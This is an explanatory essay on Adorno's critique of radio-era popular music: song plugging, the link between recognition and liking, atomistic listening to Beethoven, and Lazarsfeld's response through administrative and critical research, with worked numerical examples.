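His main example was improvisation in jazz. A player who took a solo break seemed to be doing whatever he liked, but the harmony and meter left him very few options. Adorno thought players had quickly used these up, and that the break had become a disguised version of the ending everybody expected. Even a deliberately wrong note was exciting only because listeners mentally corrected it to the right one.

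Listeners quickly learned to tell Benny Goodman's swing from Guy Lombardo's sweet music, but Adorno considered the material fundamentally identical and the differences mere trademarks. In a talk printed by The Kenyon Review, he gave the example of the clipped notes Lombardo liked to put at the end of a smooth phrase. He thought they had no musical function and served only to help people recognize the band.

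The program analyzer offers some evidence against this. The fans of hot jazz and sweet swing who disagreed about the solos were evidently reacting to what the musicians played. Their tastes differed even if, as Adorno could have replied, the industry had taught each group what to listen for. His stronger point was that both groups had to choose from a narrow range. Researchers couldn't learn from either button whether listeners would have preferred something that no station played.

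### How plugging turns recognition into liking

Plugging originally meant repeating one song until it became a hit. Adorno also used the word for the promotion of bands, personalities and whole styles. He thought standardized music needed plugging because otherwise nobody could remember which song was which. A person would probably recognize Kundry's motif in Wagner's *Parsifal* on the second hearing, but an average hit had to be repeated until people were forced to remember it. According to Adorno, any song that met a few minimum requirements could become a success if publishers, famous bands, radio and films worked together.

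Adorno had already connected familiarity with liking in a 1938 essay on the fetish character in music, reprinted in *The Culture Industry*. He wrote of a commercial piece that "to like it is almost the same thing as to recognize it". The word "like" seemed to him out of place when people had so little to choose between. An apparent preference might depend only on a detail of someone's life or the situation in which they happened to hear the song.

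Three years later, Adorno tried to explain how recognition becomes liking, using Cole Porter's song "Night and Day" as his example. At first, a listener vaguely feels that he has heard the tune before. Then he suddenly recognizes it. When he remembers the title, he also remembers that the song is a hit, so he feels part of the large crowd who know it. He is pleased with himself for identifying one song out of so many, and it now seems to belong to him. Finally he credits the song for his pleasure and decides that it is a good one. Adorno warned that these parts needn't come in a fixed order, and that nobody would notice them separately.

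He offered this as theory, without an experiment, and it combines two explanations of why repetition makes people like a song. One is that people enjoy what they know. The other is that they take repetition as a sign that everyone else likes the song, especially when an announcer introduces it as the latest smash hit. To test these separately, a researcher could play a song repeatedly to people who have no idea what others think of it, tell another group that an unfamiliar song is popular, and see whether either group comes to like the song.

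Adorno leaned toward the second idea. He claimed that repetition worked only when a powerful agency stood behind the song, since people who happily heard a hit on the radio for weeks would never put up with someone playing it repeatedly on the piano. This is weak evidence, because repeated piano playing is annoying for other reasons.

Adorno also knew that repetition could make people tire of a song, and that after a few years they laughed at styles they had once loved. He explained this as revenge for likes that had been forced on them. He thought even the wildest swing fans, known as jitterbugs, had to talk themselves into their enthusiasm, and he took this as a hopeful sign that they still had a will of their own.

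The theory is hard to test because it can now explain almost any answer. In this theory, a listener who likes the song has given in to plugging, one who later mocks it is taking revenge, and one who insists it was his own choice is ashamed to admit his dependence. Adorno did propose at least one proper test, in a footnote. Researchers could film jitterbugs while recording the music, and check whether they moved to the syncopations they claimed to be crazy about or just to the basic beat. If they moved just to the beat, he thought, part of their frenzy was pretense.

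### A weaker song that wins

Suppose a radio station surveys 100 listeners about two new songs. If nobody had heard either one before, 50 would like song A and 40 would like song B. Each time the station plays a song, two more listeners come to like it. The station has twelve slots a week for these songs, and B's publisher has persuaded it to give B ten of them.

After one week, A has 50 + (2 × 2) = 54 likes and B has 40 + (2 × 10) = 60. The station looks at the survey, concludes that the public prefers B, and gives it ten slots again. After the second week the score is 58 to 80. Every listener has answered honestly and the station has done exactly what the survey recommended, but A would have won if they had started with equal airtime:

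| Plays of A in week one | Plays of B in week one | Likes for A | Likes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 54 | 60 |
| 6 | 6 | 62 | 52 |
| 10 | 2 | 70 | 44 |

A weaker song wins if its extra plays gain it more likes than its initial deficit. Here B started 10 likes behind, and its eight extra plays gained it two likes each, or 16 in total.

The result depends heavily on how strongly repetition affects people. If each play added one like instead of two, A would still lead by 52 to 50 after the first week, despite B's advantage. The station would then switch the ten slots to A, which would lead by 62 to 52 at the end of the second week, so the survey would have corrected the publisher's influence. Adorno therefore has to show both that familiarity increases liking and that the increase is large compared with the differences between songs. The example also ignores boredom, which would eventually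 reduce the lead of a song that the station played constantly.

This example also treats surveys more favorably than Adorno did, because A counts as the better song on the grounds that more people would like it after equal exposure. Adorno thought that the quality of music depended on how the composer had put it together, and that listeners' likes couldn't settle it even under fair conditions.

### How the industry chose its hits

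The best evidence about plugging comes from a colleague, Duncan MacDougald, who wrote about jazz for magazines such as *Down Beat* and *Variety*. For a chapter of *Radio Research 1941*, he followed songs from their writing to their sale as sheet music, interviewing people in the business and collecting figures from the trade press. He estimated that about sixty publishers listened to 50,000 songs a year, including many that writers had offered to several firms. They published and promoted about 2,000 of them, and 350 to 400 got extensive radio exposure.

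Airplay was concentrated on a small number of songs. Of the 21,038 pieces in one set of performance records for 1938, 388 accounted for 47 percent of all performances. The three main network stations in New York played "Says My Heart" 258 times in four weeks, about nine times a day. Fifteen publishers produced about 90 percent of the hits, and film companies owned or controlled eight of these publishers.

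MacDougald describes a publisher's campaign to promote a song, which lasted ten to fifteen weeks. The publisher first sent copies of the song to radio stations and performers. Then its song pluggers spent their evenings in hotels and nightclubs, begging bandleaders to play it. The campaign ended in a "drive week", when they tried to get as many network performances as possible to push the song to the top of the "sheet", a weekly list of the most-played songs. Producers of sponsored programs often refused to consider anything outside the top ten or fifteen. So a song could get more airtime because it had already been played a lot, without anybody finding out whether listeners liked it.

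The bandleader Artie Shaw, whom MacDougald quotes, said that few leaders played a new song just because they thought it was good. They waited for a publisher to assure them that the song was the firm's top priority and had money behind it. Bandleaders and singers agreed that audiences usually disliked a song at first and had to hear it several times before it caught on. Their account fits Adorno's view of recognition, although it's only the impression of people whose job was to repeat songs.

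This evidence strongly supports the claim that the industry decided what listeners got to know. Lazarsfeld and Stanton apparently found it convincing too. In their introduction to *Radio Research 1941*, they wrote that a song would probably be a hit once the publisher had decided to plug it, and that the man in the street had no idea he was following a choice made weeks earlier. This was quite a concession from two men who had built a machine for recording likes. But MacDougald did not work independently of Adorno, whom he thanked for continual help with the theory and the final report.

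MacDougald's findings also don't support everything Adorno took from them. In the talk printed in The Kenyon Review, Adorno said plugging followed the interests of publishers and not the response of listeners. But MacDougald reports that publishers anxiously watched sales during a campaign. If the sheet music wasn't selling after drive week and a few more weeks of plugging, they gave the song up as a "dog" and moved on to another. The public could therefore end a song's campaign by not buying the sheet music, though it had no say in which songs publishers chose to plug.

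The public seems to have often rejected the songs it was pushed to like. No more than twenty songs a year sold 100,000 copies of sheet music, while 350 to 400 were played extensively on the radio, so only about one in eighteen or twenty of the heavily promoted songs did that well. After the cowboy ballad "The Last Round-Up" became a huge success, publishers flooded the market with similar songs, but only one became a big hit. A defender of Adorno could fairly answer that the publishers were competing with each other, so their songs couldn't all succeed, however obedient the public was. Still, these figures give no reason to think that the amount of promotion always decided which songs succeeded.

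MacDougald himself sometimes explained hits by listeners' taste. He remarked that a sentimental ballad such as "There's a Gold-Mine in the Sky" would far outsell an entire Cole Porter musical comedy score because the public preferred simple melodies and commonplace lyrics. He also thought that brilliant arrangements by musicians such as Duke Ellington contributed more to hits than people realized. Both remarks assume that listeners respond to the music and not just to how often they have heard it.

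### Do people like what they hear most?

Adorno's most direct evidence about liking was a study of high school boys, which he described in the talk printed by The Kenyon Review. The boys tended to think the songs with the most airplay were the most popular, and they tended to like the songs they considered popular. Adorno concluded that listeners become a crowd by following what they believe to be one.

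He gave no numbers, not even how many boys took part. The pattern may also have arisen because stations played the songs people liked, or because the boys assumed that everybody shared their taste. Adorno considered the first explanation but rejected it because the study of the song industry had shown that publishers, not listeners, decided what to plug. But publishers dropped songs that didn't sell, so listeners' likes probably did have some influence on what stations played.

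A magazine poll in MacDougald's chapter raises a similar problem. In January 1940, readers of *Down Beat* voted on the best alto saxophonist. The bandleader Jimmy Dorsey got 5,109 votes. Johnny Hodges, who played in Ellington's orchestra and was less famous than Dorsey, got 1,219, although MacDougald says musicians and jazz experts considered Hodges vastly superior. The gap was smaller in *Metronome*'s poll, 975 to 594.

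Publicity very likely helped Dorsey, but it could have done so without changing anybody's taste, because readers who had never noticed Hodges couldn't vote for him. A vote total reflects both how many people know a musician and how much they like him. A researcher can correct for this by playing both musicians to the same people and asking them to compare. But if repeated exposure has changed what people enjoy, as Adorno believed, playing both recordings once won't undo that change.

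MacDougald suggested an experiment that would have come closer to settling the matter. Researchers would take three new songs that big publishers were about to plug and three from small firms that couldn't afford to. They would remove the names of the writers and publishers, then play the songs to five music professionals and five ordinary listeners. MacDougald expected that neither group would find the big publishers' songs much better.

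Such a test could have shown whether promoted songs had an advantage before the promotion began. But with only ten judges and six songs, finding no difference would have meant little. The test also would not have measured the effect of repetition. To measure that, researchers would need to decide at random which listeners heard which songs more often, then compare how much the groups liked the same songs. To separate the effect of familiarity from the influence of the crowd, they would also have to vary what listeners believed about a song's popularity. Neither the industry study nor the survey of high school boys did this.

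### If some liking doesn't come from exposure

A few firms controlled which songs the public came to know, and repetition probably helped those songs. But the evidence doesn't show that recognition and liking are "almost the same thing", as the argument claims. If they were, far fewer of the publishers' songs would have flopped.

Dismissing likes as evidence because something produced them also has a problem, since something produced every like, including Adorno's for Beethoven, which owed a good deal to a childhood and training full of serious music. *Radio Research 1941* includes a study by Edward Suchman of 800 people who listened to classical music on New York's city station. The editors write that some of them would never have developed an interest in good music without radio, though they also needed encouragement from people they knew. This supports Adorno's view that the supply of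 music shapes taste. But if a taste for plugged songs is suspect because radio created it, so is a taste for symphonies that began the same way.

According to *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination*, Adorno used "spontaneous appreciation" to mean an experience that was both informed and attentive. He therefore accepted that good listeners were influenced, and objected only to certain kinds of influence. He thought that learning to follow a symphony gave people a new ability, while plugging only got them to accept a product. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on a judgment about which music is worth learning to hear, and many of his critics have called that judgment elitist.

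A narrower version of the argument doesn't need it. Suppose that half of what people like about a song comes from the song and half from repetition. A survey of likes would still be useful to CBS, because the network doesn't need to know where people's tastes came from to predict whether they will keep listening tomorrow. The survey would be much worse evidence that the network is giving people what they want, if that means what they would choose after hearing a wider range of music on equal terms. Listeners can't report that preference because they've never had the chance to form it.

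Researchers could remove part of the problem by testing recordings that nobody had heard before, as they often could with the program analyzer. No listener would then press the green button just because a publisher had plugged that song. But listeners would still be used to thirty-two-bar choruses after years of hearing them, and a song that broke the pattern would have to appeal to them on first hearing.

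## Can scores for single moments add up to a judgment of a whole piece?

Adorno's second objection would apply even to listeners whom no publisher had influenced. He thought a passage in a Beethoven symphony got its meaning from its place in the whole movement, so a list of the moments people enjoyed would miss what was most important about the music. He also thought radio encouraged people to hear a piece as a series of separate attractive moments, and a moment-by-moment record of likes would be well suited to this "atomistic listening", as he called it.

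Adorno made the argument in "The Radio Symphony: An Experiment in Theory", his chapter of *Radio Research 1941*. He analyzed how broadcasting changed a symphony's structure. He studied no listeners and never mentioned the program analyzer, but he did explain why he wouldn't begin with listeners' reactions. If broadcasting turned a symphony into something closer to light entertainment, he reasoned, then people who reported a sudden delight in Beethoven were really describing their delight in something else.

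### Four notes and an oboe

Beethoven's Fifth Symphony opens with three short notes and a long one. They hardly make a tune, and Adorno wrote that the motif was nothing in itself. But Beethoven built the first movement from its rhythm. He kept changing the motif's pitches, passed it between groups of instruments, used it in both the foreground and the background, and made it grow from very soft to very loud. Adorno claimed that the opening notes matter because of what Beethoven goes on to do with them, so a listener fully hears the first bar only after reaching the last. He thought that in a good performance, a movement of seven or fifteen minutes seemed to take a single moment.

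When the opening music returns later in the movement, an oboe briefly plays alone. Adorno said this was striking only by contrast with the mass of strings. He considered it rather poor as a sound to enjoy for its own sake, but thought musicians who judged it that way were wrong to conclude that Beethoven couldn't write well for orchestra.

A listener might press the green button during an oboe solo and press nothing during the strings before it. The tape would correctly show when the listener felt pleasure, but it would be misleading about the cause, because the solo's effect depended on the strings. A producer who cut the strings to reach the oboe sooner would ruin the effect the listener liked.

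In *On Popular Music*, Adorno gave another example from Beethoven's "Appassionata" piano sonata, where the opening music returns with great force after a violent outburst. If a pianist started at the return, he wrote, "all is lost". He thought this couldn't happen to a hit song, because its framework was standard. Yet he noticed that even in hit songs, people were more likely to like a detail at the start of the chorus than one in the middle of the bridge, the contrasting section. So even in the music best suited to atomistic listening, a score for one moment would partly measure where that moment came in the song.

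### What radio did to Beethoven

Adorno's explanation of how radio encouraged atomistic listening begins with loudness. He compared a live symphony to a cathedral, which a person can enter, and a broadcast to a table-sized model of one. An orchestra's sound surrounds the audience in a hall, but at home it came out of one loudspeaker, and people turned it down. Radio also narrowed the range between the softest and loudest sounds. Adorno thought this especially damaged Beethoven's music. In his view, the four notes that open the Fifth Symphony were too simple to need repeating unless the repetitions built tension, and without that tension listeners heard only repetition.

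Radio blurred the instruments as well. Beethoven sometimes divided a melody between the first violins and the less brilliant second violins or violas, so that the important notes stood out. Over the air, the first and second violins sounded the same. Adorno thought that when these connections were harder to hear, a symphony turned into a string of neat tunes. He called this quotation listening, because people heard the Fifth as if it were a set of excerpts. He compared it to a joke about old ladies who enjoy *Hamlet* but find that it consists of quotations.

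Defenders of radio could answer that a flawed broadcast was better than no symphony, and that newcomers wouldn't miss the finer details. Adorno replied that the flaws affected newcomers most, since they had no live performance to compare with the broadcast. He also doubted that radio could be a first step toward a better understanding, because it taught people to want colorful sounds, and Beethoven offered fewer of these than Wagner or even the dance bands.

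Lazarsfeld and Stanton were more optimistic in their introduction to the volume. They thought composers who relied more on melody and had a less rigid style might suit radio better, so broadcasters could help new composers find an audience.

The technical part of Adorno's argument is dated, since a modern stereo recording preserves far more of an orchestra's range than a radio did in 1941. If poor sound made people listen atomistically, better sound should have helped. Adorno himself gave a reason to doubt that the loudspeaker was the main cause. In the talk that The Kenyon Review published, he suspected that even the select audiences of the New York and Boston orchestras now listened "in radio terms", because they resisted modern music and wanted Beethoven's Seventh again and again. He blamed radio for this too, but audiences may have listened mainly for the good tunes long before radio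 existed. Adorno admitted that comparing listeners before and after radio was difficult.

### Teaching children to recognize themes

Adorno believed that NBC was also teaching atomistic listening in schools. The *NBC Music Appreciation Hour*, which the conductor Walter Damrosch led from 1928 to 1942, was a weekly classical music program for children. According to Hullot-Kentor's introduction to *Current of Music*, at the program's height more than 7 million students in over 70,000 schools heard it as part of their required lessons. Students had worksheets for the concerts, and teachers had a guide and tests.

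Adorno followed the broadcasts and read the printed materials. His study stayed in the archives at Columbia University until *The Musical Quarterly* published it in 1994, as Carone (2003) recounts in *Adorno e a educação musical pelo rádio*. The program was supposed to lead children from the outside of music to the inside. One course introduced the instruments, and others covered the images in music, its forms, and the lives of composers. It treated themes as part of the outside, because they were easy, and structure as part of the inside. Adorno objected that children could understand the two only together, since a theme in a symphony is material for what follows. A child waiting for the flute might recognize it correctly without following the music.

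The course on form tried to teach structure, but Adorno thought it made the subject pointless. It described sonata form, the pattern of many first movements in classical symphonies, as an exposition, a development and a recapitulation, or A-B-A. He expected a child to conclude that this was a lot of fuss about nothing. He thought children needed to learn that Beethoven develops his material all the way through, not just in the development section.

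Adorno's own suggestion was that teachers have children sing "London Bridge Is Falling Down", which they had learned without thinking that it had a theme, and then show them how the tune repeats and varies one small motif. This seems like a good lesson, but it relies on children already knowing the song, which is slightly at odds with Adorno's suspicion of familiar tunes.

Adorno accepted that recognition was important in musical experience, but he disliked the program's claim that children come to love music once they can whistle it or go over it in their minds. Carone reports that Adorno compared this love to a miser's pleasure in his gold, because the child enjoyed possessing a piece of knowledge.

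Hullot-Kentor considers the study one of the most vituperative things Adorno wrote, and thinks its intensity may have weakened it. A more basic problem is that Adorno analyzed the lessons but did not study the pupils. He could show that NBC asked children to recognize themes, but not that they were worse at following a symphony afterward. Some of them may have started with the themes and gone on to hear the structure, as the program intended.

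### Two orders, one score

The easiest way to combine scores for single moments is to add or average them, but the result doesn't depend on the order of the moments. Suppose 100 people hear a piece with four passages of equal length. Heard on their own, the quiet opening would get 30 likes, the build-up 40, the climax 80 and the close 50, for a total of 200. If the climax is moved to the beginning, the build-up leads only to the close, but the total is still 200 as long as each passage keeps its likes.

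This is a bit unfair to the buttons, because people's reactions to a passage depend partly on what they have just heard. So suppose that each passage also gains one like for every ten that the passage before it would get on its own:

| Original order | Likes | Changed order | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet opening | 30 | Climax | 80 |
| Build-up | 40 + 3 = 43 | Quiet opening | 30 + 8 = 38 |
| Climax | 80 + 4 = 84 | Build-up | 40 + 3 = 43 |
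| Close | 50 + 8 = 58 | Close | 50 + 4 = 54 |
| **Total** | **215** | **Total** | **215** |

The totals are equal again because every passage except the last adds a tenth of its own likes to the next. Under this rule, only a change of the last passage can affect the total. If 70 people wanted to hear the original version again and 40 wanted to hear the changed one, nobody could tell this from the sum of the likes.

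A different rule could give a different result. If a build-up added a lot to a climax but nothing to a quiet passage, for example, the original order would score higher. But to learn how reactions to single moments combine into an overall opinion, researchers would also have to ask listeners for that opinion. Looking at the program profile would help too, because the graph shows the order of the moments, which is lost in an average.

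### How context changed the button presses

The analyzer team knew that listeners didn't judge each second in isolation. Hollonquist and Suchman's chapter in Lazarsfeld and Stanton's *Radio Research 1942-1943* (1944) has many examples, and the best one concerns applause. A variety show had ten breaks for applause, lasting 10.5 seconds on average. Applause sounds much the same whoever it is for, but listeners liked it more when they had liked the act before it (a correlation of +.75). The researchers called this carry-over and found that it also softened the reaction to a commercial that followed something popular.

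Listeners also reacted to what they expected. If they knew a song, they started pressing green during the opening bars. If the song wasn't popular yet, they were almost always indifferent at first, and likes came gradually. In another program, an announcer introduced a famous veteran with a long speech in the old vaudeville style. Likes fell from 20 to 10 in nine seconds, then jumped to 22 when the announcer said the man's name.

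Listeners' reactions also depended on a program's mood. One comedy drama portrayed a pleasant small-town family, but dislikes rose whenever a quarrelsome child appeared. A listener complained of getting "enough of that stuff at home". People enjoying a program of sentimental songs objected to whistling and humorous music, which they might have liked in another show.

Other programs failed because listeners had no "frame of reference", meaning they didn't know how to understand what they were hearing. One told the life story of a European politician, portrayed as a pupil of the devil. The narrator was the devil, but he didn't reveal this until the end. Dislikes peaked every time he spoke, and the average score fell steadily.

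This case comes closest to Adorno's remark about the first and last bars. Once listeners knew who the narrator was, they could make sense of the earlier scenes, but by then they had already pressed the red button. The researchers thought it was a mistake to reveal the narrator so late, and for radio they were probably right, since confused listeners can switch to another station. But plenty of good detective stories save the explanation for the end. The buttons could record listeners' pleasure at the solution, but not a change of mind about the scenes that had puzzled them.

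An interviewer could ask about that afterward, which is a good but partial answer to Adorno. If a listener said that the child had spoiled the happy family, the researchers would know that the problem was the contrast and not simply the child's voice.

In one case that Hollonquist and Suchman report, the researchers checked each person's interview against the tape in detail and drew a new curve. It correlated .86 with the original, so the interviews changed the general ranking of the parts little. This supports using the buttons as a guide to which parts people liked, but it doesn't show whether reactions to the parts add up to an opinion of the whole.

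### Did the moments predict the overall opinion?

The average of people's reactions to single moments did reflect, to some extent, how they judged a whole program. Scores generally rose with people's questionnaire ratings. In one test, listeners who had heard three earlier broadcasts in a series compared them with the fourth. Those who ranked the fourth broadcast best had an average score of +1.23, while those who ranked it worst averaged −.06.

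The momentary scores were less useful for telling a good program from an excellent one. Listeners who rated a program's content "one of the best" and those who rated it "very good" had the same average, 1.12. These are also group averages, so they don't show how well the buttons predicted one person's opinion. A fan who has already decided to like a show may press green more often for that reason, in which case the overall opinion would produce the momentary scores rather than result from them.

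The tests mostly used ordinary radio programs, which are easier to divide up than a symphony. A variety show is a series of acts, so someone who enjoys most of the acts will probably enjoy the show. Adorno's argument is about music in which the connections between the parts matter most. It is a fair criticism of what listeners reported only if they could hear those connections.

One test suggests that listeners notice when a program doesn't hold together as a whole. A half-hour program contained 28 separate episodes, and listeners got no sense of movement from beginning to end. But the test also suggests that listeners have trouble following connections between distant scenes. When characters returned after several scenes, most listeners had completely forgotten them.

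If people lose track of a character in half an hour, they may well miss much subtler connections in music. Adorno pointed out that the second theme of Beethoven's "Waldstein" sonata turns the intervals of the first upside down. Anyone who reads music can check this in the score, but an audience may not hear it. Listeners might sense that the themes belong together without knowing why, or they might notice nothing.

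Finding out would require listening tests. Researchers could play a movement as Beethoven wrote it to one group and a rearranged version to another, then ask both groups for an overall judgment. The listeners would have to be new to the piece, since anyone who knew the Fifth would notice the change. "The Radio Symphony" contains no test of this kind. When Adorno wrote that a fifteen-minute movement could feel like one moment, he was describing how a trained musician might hear it, and it's hard to say how many other people heard it that way.

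If most listeners followed only short stretches of the music, button presses would have been a fairer record of their experience than Adorno allowed. He could still have said that these listeners were missing what was best in the music, but that is a claim about how people ought to listen, which counting likes can't settle.

### Adorno's "heresy"

Adorno later objected less to listening for details. In *Beautiful Passages (Schöne Stellen)*, which appeared in English in 2025, he still made fun of people who pick out favorite tunes, including an Austrian gentleman who played the Toreador march from *Carmen* all evening without tiring of it. But he now thought listening only for the whole had become one-sided too. He called his defense of single passages a "heresy" against what he had otherwise championed.

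Adorno argued that a musical whole exists only through the succession of its parts, and that performers spoiled many pieces by hurrying past each moment to get to the whole. Some details had a color that didn't disappear into the larger structure, and he was sometimes tempted to look for the best of music there. One example was a line from Haydn's *The Seasons* about a farmer walking behind his plow, which he had remembered since childhood. He admitted that his choices depended on his own life and that other people might love different passages.

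If, as Adorno conceded, a detail can be worth loving for itself, then someone who presses the green button at the right moment may be having a real musical experience, even if they can't describe the piece's form. But when Adorno explained what moved him in a detail, he still referred to the music around it. One of his favorite passages was the end of a Bach fugue in E major, where an eloquent melody rises above the other voices after a "deadly serious" descent. A listener who pressed green there might have liked the melody or the relief after the descent, and a researcher would have to ask which.

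## What did Adorno do instead of counting likes, and how did Lazarsfeld answer him?

At the radio project, Adorno did his own research, though his colleagues often couldn't see how it counted as research. He analyzed what radio did to music, interviewed people, sorted listeners into types and worked on plans for experiments. Lazarsfeld badly wanted this work to succeed. He kept asking Adorno to turn his ideas into something the staff could check, and in 1941 he published an essay explaining Adorno's kind of research to American readers.

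### Starting with the radio instead of the listener

Adorno first wrote the memorandum "Music in Radio" in English, single-spaced and without margins, and told Benjamin it was "in effect a small book". Hullot-Kentor's introduction to *Current of Music* describes the memorandum as a study in physiognomy. A physiognomist claims to read a person's character from the face, and Adorno similarly tried to read the tendencies of American society from the sound of its radios.

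Adorno paid close attention to background noise, for example. Stations in the 1930s mostly broadcast live performances, and radio sets added a steady hiss, which he called the "hear-stripe". He thought the music appeared against this noise as a film appears on a screen, so people at home heard something like a picture of a concert, though broadcasters presented it as the concert itself. He thought better sound wouldn't solve this, because radio would still be imitating a performance somewhere else.

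Adorno proposed that musicians stop broadcasting over the radio and play *on* it, as they play on a violin. They could then use the noise and distortion as part of the music. But when he summarized the memorandum for his colleagues in January 1939, he presented this idea and then confessed his "utmost skepticism" about composing for radio in this way. Lazarsfeld had hired him to help improve music on the air, so he probably didn't welcome this.

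The hear-stripe is a good observation, and a survey would probably have missed it, because people stop noticing a noise that is always there. It's much harder to say what it shows about society. An engineer could fairly call it a fault in the equipment, and only someone who already has a theory of society would find social meaning in it.

The central idea of the memorandum was the fetish, which Adorno defined as something people have made but no longer recognize as human work, so they worship it as if it had a value of its own. Lazarsfeld quoted this definition in his own memoir, which appeared in the same 1969 volume as Adorno's. One of Adorno's examples was the cult of Stradivarius violins, even though the average listener can't tell a Stradivarius from any other good violin. Lazarsfeld admitted that such examples were vivid and helped readers see what Adorno meant, but he also found Adorno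 as irritating and prone to digression in English as in German.

A simple experiment could test part of the fetish theory. Researchers would play the same violin recording to two groups of 100 people and tell only one group that the instrument is a Stradivarius. If 60 people in that group like the recording and 45 in the other, the name has added 15 likes. The experiment would measure how far listeners respond to a famous name instead of a sound, though it wouldn't show that they are alienated from human work in general. It would also follow Adorno's recommendation that likes be the endpoint of a study that begins with something else.

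### Interviews, tears and two popular songs

*Current of Music* also includes several of Adorno's papers on method, one of them about using "elaborate personal interviews" for the project. Lazarsfeld did not object to long interviews. The project's best-known ones began when Cantril suggested open conversations with a few fans of typical programs. Herta Herzog, a psychologist who had studied with Lazarsfeld in Vienna, took up the idea with fans of a quiz show. According to Lazarsfeld, she later worked with Adorno on a similar study of women who listened to daytime serials, so the two camps could cooperate at least on interviewing.

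People in the radio industry whom Adorno interviewed complained that his questions were biased and that he distorted their answers. Lazarsfeld defended him to Cantril and Stanton, saying that such misunderstandings were common in these meetings. But an open interview gives the interviewer a lot of freedom, and an interviewer with a firm theory can easily hear only the answers that fit it.

Adorno was interested in experiments too. He wrote a paper of almost forty pages on the problem of experimenting in music psychology, and a shorter one on an experiment with two popular songs. The experiment concerned whether people's preferences depended on the "material" or the "treatment", roughly the song or its arrangement. This is a good question, because knowing that someone likes a recording doesn't show which of the two they like.

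A simple way to separate the two is to record both songs in both arrangements and play each of the four versions to a different group of 100 listeners. Suppose they gave these numbers of likes:

| | Plain arrangement | Swing arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Song A | 40 | 60 |
| Song B | 45 | 65 |

Changing the arrangement from plain to swing adds 20 likes to either song, while replacing song A with song B adds only 5. These listeners care much more about the arrangement than about the song. If a station had played only the swing version of A and the plain version of B, it would have counted 60 likes for A and 45 for B, and wrongly concluded that people preferred song A.

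Such a result would support Adorno's view that one hit song could easily replace another. It would fit less well with his view that the differences between bands were mere trademarks, since listeners would be responding strongly to what the musicians did with the song.

The typology of listeners caused the most trouble. Lazarsfeld wanted to know whether a researcher could find fetishism by questioning a sample of radio listeners. He and Adorno agreed that Adorno would first describe the types of listener and the staff would then use a questionnaire to count how many people belonged to each. For this they needed indicators, meaning answers or behavior that an interviewer could use to identify a person's type.

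*Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination* quotes Adorno describing listeners whose hidden sexual desires are set free by music. He thought this applied particularly to women who treat music as an image of a male partner and yield to it. He took weeping as the sign of this attitude, and thought that amateurs wept but "the musician will practically never" do so.

An interviewer can ask listeners whether they weep, but people cry at music for many reasons, such as grief or a memory of home, so counting those who weep wouldn't tell us how many have hidden desires. Lazarsfeld was right to reject this as a basis for a questionnaire. The remark about musicians is also a factual claim, which Adorno could have checked by asking a few orchestras.

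Lazarsfeld recognized that the difficulty went beyond Adorno's vagueness. In his memoir he compared fetishism to anomie, the sociologist Émile Durkheim's word for a breakdown of the rules that hold a society together. Durkheim was describing a society, but later researchers used the word for a trait that varies between individuals. A questionnaire can measure that trait, but it may not measure what Durkheim meant, because people in a society without firm rules could all give calm answers.

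### Lazarsfeld between praise and doubt

To handle the data, Lazarsfeld had hired Gerhart Wiebe, a good jazz musician with a doctorate in psychology. He hoped that Wiebe and Adorno would combine European theory with American research, but the two didn't get along. *Adorno a Lazarsfeld* (Reifová, 1999) reports that people who remembered the project said Adorno treated Wiebe as the essence of American barbarism. This account is secondhand, but Lazarsfeld also wrote that working together became difficult for them.

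In the spring of 1938, Lazarsfeld was still writing to Cantril and Stanton that Adorno's ideas were brilliant and important. He asked for the memorandum so that he could send it to experts and win wider support for Adorno. After reading it, he decided that sending it out would make things worse. Lazarsfeld recalled that he wrote Adorno a detailed criticism and that they agreed on a much shorter paper for the experts to discuss.

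By December Lazarsfeld had begun to doubt Adorno himself as well as his text. In a letter to Stanton quoted in *Current of Music*, he wrote that Adorno might have "just a queer way of behaving", which someone might cure him of, or "a basically wrong attitude", which disqualified him despite his abilities. Lazarsfeld didn't settle on the second explanation, or at least not for long, because he went on defending the value of Adorno's work and later tried to explain it in print.

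### Administrative and critical research

Lazarsfeld explained administrative research, the kind he did, in *Remarks on Administrative and Critical Communications Research*. It appeared in 1941, after Adorno's work for the project had ended, in the same issue of the Horkheimer institute's journal as *On Popular Music*. In such research, Lazarsfeld wrote, an agency has a goal, such as selling goods or raising people's intellectual standards, and researchers find out who is listening, what they prefer and which ways of presenting a program work best.

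Lazarsfeld illustrated this with a fable that a group of researchers had written during discussions in 1939 and 1940. A radio speaker warns the public about subversive activities by a few foreigners, and attacks on foreigners in general follow. The horrified broadcasters call in researchers, who interview listeners and find that many took the warning to apply to all foreigners. They also find that hostility had been growing for years. The researchers help write new programs, test them on a small sample, and watch the hostility decline.

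At the end, the broadcasters look back at their own part in the affair. One had wanted extra publicity for the speech because it was so timely. Another had got the topic from an acquaintance whose organization wanted stricter control of foreigners. Only after the damage do they realize that they had shared the listeners' prejudices. Nobody had asked the researchers to look into this, even though the people paying for the study were part of what needed studying. This is surprisingly close to Adorno's complaint about administrative research.

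Critical research would begin there. Lazarsfeld took the idea from Horkheimer and his examples from Adorno. He thought critical research differed from administrative research in having a theory of where society was heading and a set of basic human values by which to judge the effects of the media. He divided it into four steps:

1. The researcher starts with a theory, based on general observation, that society is becoming a "promotional culture" in which people have to advertise everything.
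2. The researcher studies something in particular, such as a hit song, and works out how it expresses this trend and strengthens it.
3. The researcher asks what this does to people, and whether it endangers their dignity, freedom and cultural values.
4. The researcher considers remedies, if there are any.

Lazarsfeld gave the example of a beer advertisement in which a man throws away a newspaper full of the war in Europe, and the caption tells readers they can find peace at home with a beer. An administrative researcher would ask whether the advertisement sells beer, while a critical researcher would ask what happens to people's wish for peace when they see it used as a slogan millions of times.

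Lazarsfeld knew many colleagues would object that critical research spent its effort on "showing up" things and offered few facts or useful suggestions. He answered that in nineteenth-century England, parliamentary reports and Dickens's novels had exposed child labor and slums before anyone knew how to get rid of them. He thought critics of culture might be doing something similar, and that other researchers should be patient with them. His answer is generous, but readers could check the parliamentary reports by visiting a factory, and it's much less obvious how they could check whether radio was damaging someone's spontaneity.

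### Could any finding have proved Adorno wrong?

Lazarsfeld mentioned almost in passing that critical researchers steadily try to refine and support their theory, but that the theory is "taken for granted prior to any special study". This is a serious problem for the four steps, because a researcher who follows them asks how a song expresses the promotional culture without ever having to ask whether it does.

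In another example, Lazarsfeld applies Adorno's idea that people mock old hits out of revenge to the way they react to old clothes. When a cinema audience laughs at the fashions in a ten-year-old newsreel, the laughter perhaps gives people the strength to submit to this year's styles.

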